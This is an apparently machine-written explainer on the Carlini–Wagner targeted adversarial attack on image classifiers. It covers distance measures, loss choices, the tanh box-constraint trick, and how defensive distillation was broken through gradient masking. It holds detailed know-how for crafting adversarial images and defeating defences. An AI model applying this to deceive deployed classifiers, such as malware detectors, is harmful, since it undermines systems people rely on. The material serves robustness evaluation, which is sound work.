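# Targeted adversarial attacks with a tanh change of variables and a distortion penalty

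## The problem the attack solves

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For images, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley published in 2016, finds such images by numerical optimisation. Given an image and a chosen wrong label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label. Researchers use it to test classifiers and especially defences, which are changes to a model or its training intended to make adversarial examples harder to find.

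### Classifiers, logits and access

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns one number per class. A greyscale image is a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one per pixel; a colour image has three numbers per pixel. Call this list x and its length n. A neural network first computes raw class scores from x, the logits Z(x)₁, Z(x)₂ and so on, which can take any value. A last step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

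F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It preserves their order, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. That class is the classifier's output, C(x).

The attack needs gradients, the rates at which each logit changes with each pixel. Computing them requires the model's architecture and weights, which is called white-box access. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and says the main reason to study it is to test models against worst-case adversaries. Few real attackers know that much, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call the assumption realistic because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack that, and use the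 result against the original. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, add that a model able to withstand attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with less, though the reverse does not hold.

A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier assigns the altered image to a class t that the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The difference matters in malware detection, where an attacker gains from passing off a malicious program as benign but not from the opposite error. Untargeted attacks are easier in theory, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. In practice, according to the 2019 guide, running a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn can work better than a single untargeted run. Many untargeted attacks lower the correct class's score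 while targeted attacks raise another class's score, so the two searches can produce different images.

### Measuring the change

The "smallest change" to an image x is defined only once we choose a distance. We call the change δ, so the altered image is x + δ. Most of the literature uses one of three distances, and a two-pixel image can show how they differ. In this example, both pixels start at 0.5. Change A moves them to 0.8 and 0.1, so δ = (0.3, −0.4). Change B moves only the first pixel, to 0.95, so δ = (0.45, 0).

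- L0 counts the altered pixels: 2 for A, 1 for B.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 for A, 0.45 for B.
- L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4 for A, 0.45 for B.

One change to an image can be smaller than another under L0 and L2 but larger under L∞, so the nearest adversarial example can depend on which distance is used. Carlini and Wagner built a separate attack for each distance, and they concede that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. The L2 attack is the basic one, and "distortion" here means L2 distortion unless stated otherwise.

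Distortion figures from different papers aren't always in the same units. Carlini and Wagner report plain L2 distances on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, while some earlier work divides by the number of pixels before taking the square root. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each, this divides every distance by 28, so a distortion of 0.058 in the older unit is an L2 distance of about 1.6.

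### The constrained problem

With x and t fixed, the attack has to find the δ that solves

minimise D(x, x + δ)

subject to C(x + δ) = t

and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where D is the chosen distance. The last line is the box constraint: every pixel must keep a legal value. A method that tackles the problem in this form is a minimum-norm attack. The main alternative, a fixed-budget attack, starts from a distortion limit ε and accepts any success inside it.

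Gradient descent minimizes a function by taking many small steps downhill, and both constraints interfere with this. The label C(x + δ) is constant almost everywhere and jumps at decision boundaries, so it provides no slope to follow towards t. Carlini and Wagner instead add a margin loss, weighted by a constant c, to the distance. This loss falls smoothly to zero as the target's logit approaches the largest of the others from below. The box constraint is a problem because an ordinary downhill step can take a pixel from 0.98 to 1.03. They therefore write each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 for any value of w, and use gradient descent to adjust w.

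### Where the formulation comes from

Attacks on simple classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST traces them to 1988, with work on fooling linear spam filters following in 2004. The optimisation approach dates from 2013, when two groups arrived at it independently, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and posed the constrained problem above with L2 as the distance. They judged the exact solution hard to compute and solved a substitute:

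minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, t)

subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here r is the change to the image, and the loss is small when the network gives the target class a high probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and accepts limits on its variables directly. The algorithm therefore handled the box constraint, and the loss term replaced the constraint on the label. They solved the problem for different values of c and kept a solution that the network actually assigned to t.

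Szegedy and colleagues multiply the distance by a constant c and write that they search for the minimum c that works. But a larger c there holds the solution closer to the original image, so the closest success should come at the *largest* c that still works. Carlini and Wagner multiply the loss term by their constant instead, so the smallest working value is the one to look for.

Szegedy and colleagues say that their method would be exact if the loss were convex, that is, bowl-shaped with no separate local valleys. Neural network losses are not convex, so the method only approximates the minimum. It still made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label photographs it had classified correctly as "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see. But the method was slow, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes L-BFGS as nearly unusable for generating adversarial examples for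 every image in a large training set.

Carlini and Wagner kept the constrained problem and the idea of a weighted sum. They compared seven loss functions and three ways of handling the box constraint, and replaced L-BFGS with Adam, a variant of gradient descent commonly used to train neural networks. They were responding to defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

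### What an evaluator learns from the distance

Testing on random inputs is unlikely to expose rare failures. The 2019 guide gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An evaluator who cares about the worst case has to search for it. Here, that means finding the distance from x to the nearest image that the classifier assigns to t. Evaluators often summarize a model's robustness as the mean or median of that distance over many test images.

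Let d* be the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Any adversarial example at distance d proves that d* is at most d. This upper bound holds no matter how good the attack was, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered image and measure the change. The example doesn't give a lower bound, however. If the attack returns an example at distance 2.0, the nearest one might be at 1.9 or at 0.2. An attack that returns no example gives no bound on d* at all.

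A lower bound requires a proof that no image within some distance of x receives the label t. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) use a search to narrow the gap between the upper and lower bounds. They start with the distance of a Carlini–Wagner example as the upper bound and zero as the lower. A verification program, Reluplex, then tests a distance between the two. It either proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance, which raises the lower bound, or finds one, which reduces the upper. They repeat this until the gap is below 0.001. The verification problem is NP-complete, so in practice the computation can grow very rapidly with the size of the network, and the network they used had fewer than 100 hidden neurons.

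Some proofs need less computation, but they give only a lower bound, which may be well below d*. NIST also points to randomised smoothing, which gives provable L2 guarantees even for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Those guarantees apply to a smoothed version of the classifier, which averages its predictions over random noise, and not to the original network. For an ordinary large classifier, the evaluator will often have little more than an upper bound.

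The strength of the attack is therefore decisive. A weak attack returns distances that are too long, or fails outright, and either result makes the model look safer than it is. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that good robustness figures may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that an evaluator cannot tell which from the figures alone. The error also affects any summary built on the distances. If an evaluator plots, for every ε, the share of images whose measured distance exceeds ε, distances that are too long can only raise this robustness curve.

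Defensive distillation is the standard cautionary example of gradient masking, in which attacks fail for lack of a usable gradient although adversarial examples still exist. The defence trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, which also makes the second network's logits roughly a hundred times larger. Softmax then returns values so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients of the usual loss round to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and older attacks stalled. Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image they tried. For randomly chosen targets on MNIST, the mean L2 distance was 2.2 with distillation and 1.76 without. They conclude that the defence adds almost no value, which seems fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the mean rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Even so, lengthening a very short distance is much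 weaker protection than stopping 99.5% of attacks.

### Which target class

The answer also depends on t. A handwritten 4 may need only a slight change to become a 9 and a much larger one to become a 0. Carlini and Wagner report three versions:

- Average case: pick the target at random from the incorrect labels.
- Best case: attack every incorrect label and report the easiest.
- Worst case: attack every incorrect label and report the hardest.

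"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's side. This is a trap, because in security "worst case" normally means worst for the defender, which is the *best* case in this scheme. Their mean L2 distances on undefended networks show how much the choice matters:

| | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

The same CIFAR-10 network can look three times as robust when a tester quotes the worst-case column instead of the best-case one. Misclassified images also distort the comparison. An image that the classifier already gets wrong needs no change in the best case, so it counts as a distance of zero. The CIFAR-10 network was right about 80% of the time, and the test apparently included its errors. If a fifth of the entries were zeros, the best-case mean over correctly classified images would be about 0.21 instead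 of 0.17.

Attacking every incorrect label takes nine runs per image with ten classes and 999 with ImageNet's 1,000. Carlini and Wagner therefore sampled 100 ImageNet targets per image to approximate the best case (the easiest target) and the worst case (the hardest). Sampling can miss either target, so it can overstate the difficulty of the best case and understate that of the worst.

Choosing only likely targets takes less compute than sampling widely, but it can miss a class on which the attack would succeed. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks commonly used as a benchmark, limits its targeted runs to the nine classes with the highest scores. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives ImageNet examples where AutoAttack fails and an attack on a lower-ranked class succeeds, in one case the class ranked 52nd. In such cases, the evaluation overstates the model's robustness even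 if the optimiser works well.

A successful attack on any one target class gives an upper bound on the minimum untargeted distortion, but a lower bound has to cover every incorrect class. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) therefore computes a certified distance for each target class and takes the smallest.

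## Choosing a loss for the target class

Gradient descent can't use the constraint C(x + δ) = t because it provides no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function f of the altered image x′ = x + δ. They require that f(x′) ≤ 0 if and only if the classifier assigns x′ to t. Otherwise, f could reach zero while another class still had the highest score, and the attack would accept an image that doesn't work. Or f could stay positive after t had the highest score, and the attack would add unnecessary distortion to an image that already works.

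The problem then becomes

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Many functions nearly meet the requirement, but gradient descent depends on their slopes, which can differ by a factor of a million.

### Seven candidates

Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions. In the table, r is the class other than t with the highest score. F is a probability and Z is a logit, both computed on x′. The notation (e)⁺ means e if e is positive and 0 otherwise, and softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth version of (e)⁺.

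| Loss | Formula as printed | Family |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −loss(x′, t) + 1 | cross-entropy |
| f₂ | (Fᵣ − Fₜ)⁺ | probabilities |
| f₃ | softplus(Fᵣ − Fₜ) − log 2 | probabilities |
| f₄ | (0.5 − Fₜ)⁺ | probabilities |
| f₅ | −log(2Fₜ − 2) | probabilities |
| f₆ | (Zᵣ − Zₜ)⁺ | logits |
| f₇ | softplus(Zᵣ − Zₜ) − log 2 | logits |

Two of these formulas look like misprints. The loss in f₁ is cross-entropy, −log Fₜ. Minimising its negative would drive the target's probability towards zero, so f₁ has the wrong sign. In f₅, 2Fₜ − 2 is never positive because Fₜ is at most 1, so the logarithm is undefined.

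Flipping the sign of f₁ gives loss − 1, which still doesn't meet the requirement. With natural logarithms, this expression is zero or less whenever Fₜ is at least 1/e, about 0.37. It is therefore negative when the target has probability 0.40 and loses to a class with 0.60, and positive when the target has 0.35 and beats two classes with 0.33 and 0.32. No other constant would help, because cross-entropy depends only on Fₜ, while the predicted class also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The added constants don't affect the search, since they don't change any gradient. They matter only if someone uses f, instead of the classifier's label, to decide whether the attack has succeeded.

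The obvious repair for f₅ is −log(2Fₜ), which is zero at Fₜ = 0.5 and differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. Gradient descent should therefore behave the same on it as on the corrected f₁, but the published results for f₁ and f₅ clearly differ, so the formulas don't establish which losses the experiments used.

Among the other probability losses, f₂ and f₃ meet the requirement, except when classes tie exactly. f₄ is too strict. If the target class has probability 0.4 and two other classes have 0.3 each, the classifier predicts the target, but f₄ is still 0.1. The logit losses f₆ and f₇ have the same form as f₂ and f₃ and also meet the requirement, because softmax preserves the order of the classes.

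### The margin loss and κ

The margin loss follows from the definition of winning. The classifier outputs t when Zₜ is larger than every other logit. It is enough to compare Zₜ with the largest of them, so t wins when Zᵣ − Zₜ is negative. Using this difference as the loss would reward ever larger leads, at the expense of distortion. Cutting it off at zero gives f₆, and moving the cut-off to −κ gives the general form:

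f(x′) = max(Zᵣ − Zₜ, −κ)

The confidence κ ≥ 0 is the lead in logits that the target class must reach before the loss becomes constant. For example, an attacker might want a classifier with three classes to choose the second.

| Logits | Zᵣ − Zₜ | Loss, κ = 0 | Loss, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 3.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (2.5, 4.5, 1) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| (2, 5, 1) | −3 | 0 | −2 |

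In the first row, which is the original image, the logit for class 1 is 4 higher than the target's. By the second row, the target has the highest logit. With κ = 0 the loss is then flat, so only the distance term has a gradient, and the next steps pull the image back towards the original. With κ = 2 the loss keeps its slope until the third row, where the target's probability is about 0.86 instead of 0.59. The larger margin requires more distortion, so an evaluator who wants the smallest change sets κ to zero. Larger values help when an attack must transfer to another model.

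A lead of 2 makes the target e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as its rival on any network, but if a network's logits run into the hundreds, a tiny change to the image can create or erase that lead. Comparing two models at the same κ can therefore be misleading.

*Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), which describes a widely available attack library, gives the targeted loss in this form, with κ = 0 as the default. The untargeted version replaces Zᵣ − Zₜ with the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Implementations of this kind use whatever vector the model returns, so if the model ends in a softmax layer, the code will compute f₂ when the user expects f₆.

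### The comparison

Carlini and Wagner ran each of the seven losses with each of three ways of keeping pixels in range, on 1,000 random instances. For every instance they searched over the constant c in 20 steps, and each step ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, so one attack took 200,000 iterations. They report only MNIST and add that CIFAR-10 ranked the losses in the same order. These are the mean L2 distances and success rates with the tanh change of variables:

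| Loss | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f₂ | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃ | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄ | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f₅ | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f₆ | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f₇ | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

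The average-case mean distance for f₂, 3.22, is the lowest of any loss, but it covers only the 44% of instances where the attack succeeded, and those were probably the easy ones. The mean for f₂ also falls from 4.55 in the best case to 2.93 in the worst, even though the hardest target for a given image can't require less distortion than the easiest. It falls because the attack fails on more of the harder instances, which then drop out of the average.

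An evaluator can avoid this by comparing two attacks only on images where both succeeded, or by counting each failure as an infinite distance and reporting the median. Under the second method, the average-case median for f₂ is infinite because it failed more than half the time.

Of the four losses that always succeeded, f₆ has the lowest mean distance in every column. The means for f₅ and f₇ are within 7% of it, and without any measure of spread it is hard to say whether such small gaps are real. The means for f₁, the cross-entropy loss, are 25% to 29% higher than those for f₆. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which seems wrong on their own figures, since f₁ never failed and f₂, f₃ and f₄ often did.

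These distances are also not comparable with the MNIST mean of 1.76 reported for the finished attack. The average-case figure for f₆ is about twice as large, and the paper doesn't explain why. The table may list squared distances, since 1.76² is about 3.1, but that is a guess. It is safest to use the table only to rank the losses.

### Why probabilities give a poor slope

Suppose the attack moves the image a small distance ε away from the original image x. The distance term rises by ε, and the loss term falls by at most c · ε · |∇f(x)|, where |∇f(x)| is the steepness of f at x. The move can lower the total objective only if c is greater than 1/|∇f(x)|, so a loss that is nearly flat at x needs a very large c for the attack to move at all.

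Losses based on the target's probability are nearly flat when a rival class's logit is far ahead. With two classes, the target's probability is Fₜ = 1/(1 + exp(Zᵣ − Zₜ)), where Zₜ and Zᵣ are the target's and rival's logits. Its slope with respect to Zₜ − Zᵣ is Fₜ(1 − Fₜ), which is 0.25 at a tie but only about 8 × 10⁻⁷ when the rival leads by 14. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the line from an original image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on 1,000 test images from each dataset. The target's probability must therefore follow an S-shaped curve along that line, flat at first and steep near the decision boundary.

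Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The attack therefore needs a c of about a million to leave the start, but a c of 2 would be enough near success. With the larger value, the distance term has almost no influence on the later steps, so the search follows the steepest decrease in the loss and ends up far from the nearest adversarial example, or fails. Consistent with this explanation, when c could range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average value chosen for f₄ was 10⁶. The logit difference in f₆ changes at a much steadier rate, so one constant can work for the whole run.

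The same reasoning covers f₂ and f₃, which also depend on differences between probabilities. Carlini and Wagner extend it to cross-entropy as well, and there it doesn't seem to hold. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of cross-entropy for a class y:

(−1 + F_y)∇Z_y + Σ_{i≠y} Fᵢ∇Zᵢ

In a targeted attack, y is t. At the start, Fₜ is close to 0 and the leading rival's probability is often close to 1, so the expression reduces to about ∇Zᵣ − ∇Zₜ, the gradient of the margin loss. The cross-entropy gradient is close to 0 at the start of an *untargeted* attack, where y is the true class and F_y is close to 1.

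The longer distances for f₁ need another explanation, possibly that cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the target probability rises, even after the target is the most likely class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 review, identifies the cut-off as the benefit of the margin loss, because once the classifier outputs t, the algorithm only has to reduce the distance.

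Independent tests also support using logits. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack succeeded on every image with a logit loss, but failed on some with losses based on softmax outputs or cross-entropy. On those images the cross-entropy was zero, so the attack had no useful direction to follow.

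### Defensive distillation as the test case

Defensive distillation turned this numerical weakness into what looked like robustness. It relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before taking exponentials. At T = 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, where the ordinary softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The procedure has four steps:

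1. Train a network, the teacher, at a high temperature.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Training favors confident outputs, so a network whose logits are divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) rose from 5.8 to 482. Step 4 then removes the division. Logits of 200, 100 and 0 give the third class a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷, but 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero, and its gradient is also zero.

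Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced the defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It reduced the success rate of their test attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another, while changing accuracy by less than 1.37 percentage points. They also plotted the gradients shrinking as the temperature rose. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step.

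Carlini and Wagner (2016) published the first break the same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified the attack that the defence had stopped, an L0 method that changes a few pixels at a time. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and simplified the rule for picking pixels. On a distilled network, the modified attack reached its chosen target on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels. It succeeded only 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though they caution that they had tuned it for the distilled one.

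In their longer paper, which introduced the seven losses, they traced the failure of L-BFGS to the zero gradients of cross-entropy. L-BFGS no longer failed when they switched to their logit-based loss and changed nothing else, which is good evidence that the loss caused the failure and not the optimiser. Much of the problem came from computing probabilities first and then taking the logarithm. By the gradient formula above, targeted cross-entropy computed directly from the logits should keep a usable gradient.

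Using logits doesn't guarantee success. Distillation also defeated the version of the pixel-changing attack that uses logits. That version adds up the changes in all the non-target logits, so it will reject a pixel that raises the target by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class by 15. The margin loss ignores that class because it has no chance of being predicted. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the authors divided the logits by T, and they say they can't explain why.

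The new L2 attack, which never failed, needed these mean distances:

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, best case | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, average case | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, worst case | 2.60 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, best case | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, average case | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, worst case | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The average-case distance rose by 25% on MNIST and by 82% on CIFAR-10, where the best-case distance more than doubled. The paper's phrase "almost no value" therefore fits MNIST much better than CIFAR-10.

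An experiment on temperature is a better argument for their view. In the original work, the older attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner trained networks across the same range and found no relation between temperature and the mean distance of their own adversarial examples (a correlation of −0.05). Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail without moving the adversarial examples further away. They don't report the same experiment for CIFAR-10, so the larger increase there remains unexplained.

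### Losses in later attacks

The scale of the logits still matters, although the 2016 comparison used small networks and defensive distillation is now mainly a historical example. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes none of a classifier's decisions, but it can make an attack fail. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence with projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack that takes gradient steps and moves the image back inside the limit ε whenever it leaves. With untargeted cross-entropy, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack did little. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness.

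The margin loss also depends on scale, though in the Carlini–Wagner attack this does less damage. If the logits grow by a factor of 100 and κ is zero, the loss grows by 100, and a c one hundredth as large restores the original objective. The search over c can find that value. Fixed-budget attacks have no such constant, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradients of the margin loss as well. They propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which an untargeted attack maximises:

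DLR = −(Z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits of 5, 1 and 2 with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75, and multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it unchanged. A targeted version puts the target's logit in the numerator and uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator.

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. Under their improved version of PGD, the models still classified an average of 54.00% of images correctly when the attack used cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. DLR beat the margin loss only slightly on average, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better. For L2 attacks, the three losses differed only slightly. This work also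 produced AutoAttack, which runs PGD once with cross-entropy and once with targeted DLR, alongside two attacks of other kinds.

Strong attacks in 2025 and 2026 still use these losses. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) lists PGD with cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss and AutoAttack among its standard methods. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses PGD with the margin loss because this produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, which the paper attributes to the margin loss's focus on the two most likely classes. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) proves that the margin loss is negative for every correct classification and zero or positive for every error, an untargeted counterpart of the 2016 requirement.

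*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which cross-entropy fails even when the optimiser finds its exact maximum. The image that maximises the loss is still classified correctly, although another image within the same budget is misclassified. This can happen, for instance, if one image gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two rivals 0.30 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55. The classifier is right on the first image, where the cross-entropy is 0.92, and wrong on the second, where it is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the first image.

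The evidence for the margin loss is mixed. In *LP-BFGS attack* (2022), which limits the number of pixels an attacker may change, cross-entropy was the weakest of three losses on CIFAR-10 and the strongest on ImageNet. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses the margin loss for untargeted attacks and a form of cross-entropy for targeted ones. Its attacks don't use the model's gradients, but the choice is also reasonable for attacks that do, since targeted cross-entropy starts with nearly the same gradient as the margin loss. An evaluator with enough compute can run both losses and keep the adversarial example closer to each original image.

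## Keeping pixels in range

The margin loss handles the label constraint but does not keep pixels between 0 and 1. The classifier still returns logits for an image with a pixel at 1.03, so the attack can appear to succeed with an image that no file can store.

L-BFGS accepts limits on its variables but Adam doesn't, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce the box constraint with an optimiser like Adam. Projection and clipping work directly on the pixel values, and the third method is the tanh change of variables. Below, x is the current value of one pixel and x₀ is its original value.

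### Projection and clipping

Projection corrects the image after every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective at the current image.
2. Take the optimiser's usual step.
3. Set any pixel below 0 to 0 and any pixel above 1 to 1.

Projection suits plain gradient descent, but Carlini and Wagner point out that it can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, where each step includes a share of the previous one. Projection changes the image but not the stored step, so the two no longer match.

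Suppose the optimiser keeps 90% of its previous step and adds a new gradient step. A step of +0.05 would move a pixel from 0.98 to 1.03, so projection returns it to 1. The gradient then reverses and contributes -0.01 to each step. Because the stored step is still +0.05, the next three steps are +0.035, +0.022 and +0.009, and projection cancels all of them. The fourth step is negative, so the pixel leaves the limit three steps late.

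This delay is short, and a different form of momentum shortens it further. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), which presents a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack, computes momentum from the difference between successive projected images. In the example, the stored step is then +0.02, the distance the pixel actually moved. With the same 90% weight, the pixel stays at the limit for one extra step instead of three.

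Clipping inside the objective avoids the mismatch. The attack optimises a variable z that can take any value, and gives the classifier a clipped copy, min(max(z, 0), 1). The attack never clips z itself, so momentum works normally. But once z is outside the range [0, 1], small changes to it no longer change the clipped copy. If z is 1.30, the classifier receives 1.00, and it would still receive 1.00 if z fell to 1.20. The loss therefore has zero gradient with respect to z, even when a darker pixel would help. Carlini and Wagner call this a flat spot and say gradient descent can get stuck there.

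The paper's formula doesn't quite match its description of a stuck pixel, because the formula clips only the input to the loss. The distance term still depends on the unclipped value z, so it would pull z from 1.30 back towards the pixel's original value. For z to be completely stuck, the distance term would have to use the clipped value too. Even a partial flat spot could cause trouble on MNIST, where most pixels are exactly black, because any first step that darkens a black pixel takes z below 0, where the loss has no gradient.

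### The tanh change of variables

The third method stores an unrestricted number w for each pixel and computes the pixel from it:

x = ½(tanh w + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 as w goes from −∞ to ∞, so the pixel can't leave the box. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, which is mid-grey, while a w of 1 gives about 0.88 and a w of −2 gives about 0.02. In each iteration, the attack computes the image from w, evaluates the distance and the margin loss on it, and updates w. It never has to bring pixels back into range. Carlini and Wagner describe the method as a smoothed version of clipping.

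The cost is that pixels respond unevenly to changes in w. The slope of tanh w is 1 − tanh² w, and tanh w equals 2x − 1, so

dx/dw = ½(1 − (2x − 1)²) = ½(4x − 4x²) = 2x(1 − x)

This slope is 0.5 at mid-grey and approaches zero as the pixel approaches black or white.

The slope affects plain gradient descent twice. Let J be the whole objective and η the step size. By the chain rule, the gradient of J with respect to w is 2x(1 − x) times its gradient with respect to x, so one step changes w by −η · 2x(1 − x) · ∂J/∂x. The pixel then changes by about 2x(1 − x) times the change in w:

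Δx ≈ −η · (2x(1 − x))² · ∂J/∂x

Gradient descent in w is therefore approximately gradient descent in x with a different step size for each pixel:

| Pixel value | Slope 2x(1 − x) | Factor on the step in x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.00039 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0000040 |

The factors are the same for a pixel near white as for one equally near black. With the same gradient, a pixel at 0.01 moves less than 1/600 as fast as a mid-grey one.

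Adam reduces this imbalance. For each variable, it keeps running averages m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and moves the variable by η · m/(√v + ε). The small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero and is not the distortion limit of a fixed-budget attack. When the gradient keeps roughly the same size and sign, m/√v is close to 1, so w moves by about η however small the gradient is. Adam therefore cancels one of the two slope factors. With η = 0.01, a mid-grey pixel moves by about 0.005 per step and a pixel at 0.01 by about 0.0002, so the ratio between their step sizes falls from more than 600 to about 25.

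### What tanh does to the minima

A change of variables can create false stationary points, where the gradient with respect to the new variables is zero but the gradient with respect to the old ones is not. Gradient descent could stop at such a point even though a better image is nearby.

Inside the box, the tanh change of variables creates no false stationary points. The gradient with respect to w is the gradient with respect to x multiplied by 2x(1 − x), which is positive whenever x is strictly between 0 and 1, so one gradient is zero only if the other is. This is a simple case of a theorem by Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*. By that theorem, a smooth change of variables adds no false stationary points at a given place, whatever the objective, if and only if small changes in the new variables can produce every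 direction of movement that the original problem allows there.

A one-to-one map can still add stationary points. As Levin and colleagues note, x = w³ reaches every real number exactly once, but its slope is zero at w = 0. Any differentiable objective therefore gets a stationary point there, even if it falls steadily as x increases.

A point x inside the box is also a local minimum exactly when the corresponding w is. A second theorem in the paper proves this for every continuous objective, including the margin loss, which has kinks where the leading rival changes or the cut-off begins. A search that would have ended in a poor local minimum in x can therefore still end there in w.

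With tanh, no finite w puts a pixel on a face of the box, where its value is exactly 0 or 1. A smooth map that does reach the faces has a worse problem, because its slope must be zero there. At 0, for example, the pixel is at its lowest allowed value, so the map is at its minimum. Levin and colleagues prove more generally that a smooth map onto a set with edges of this kind always adds false stationary points for some objectives.

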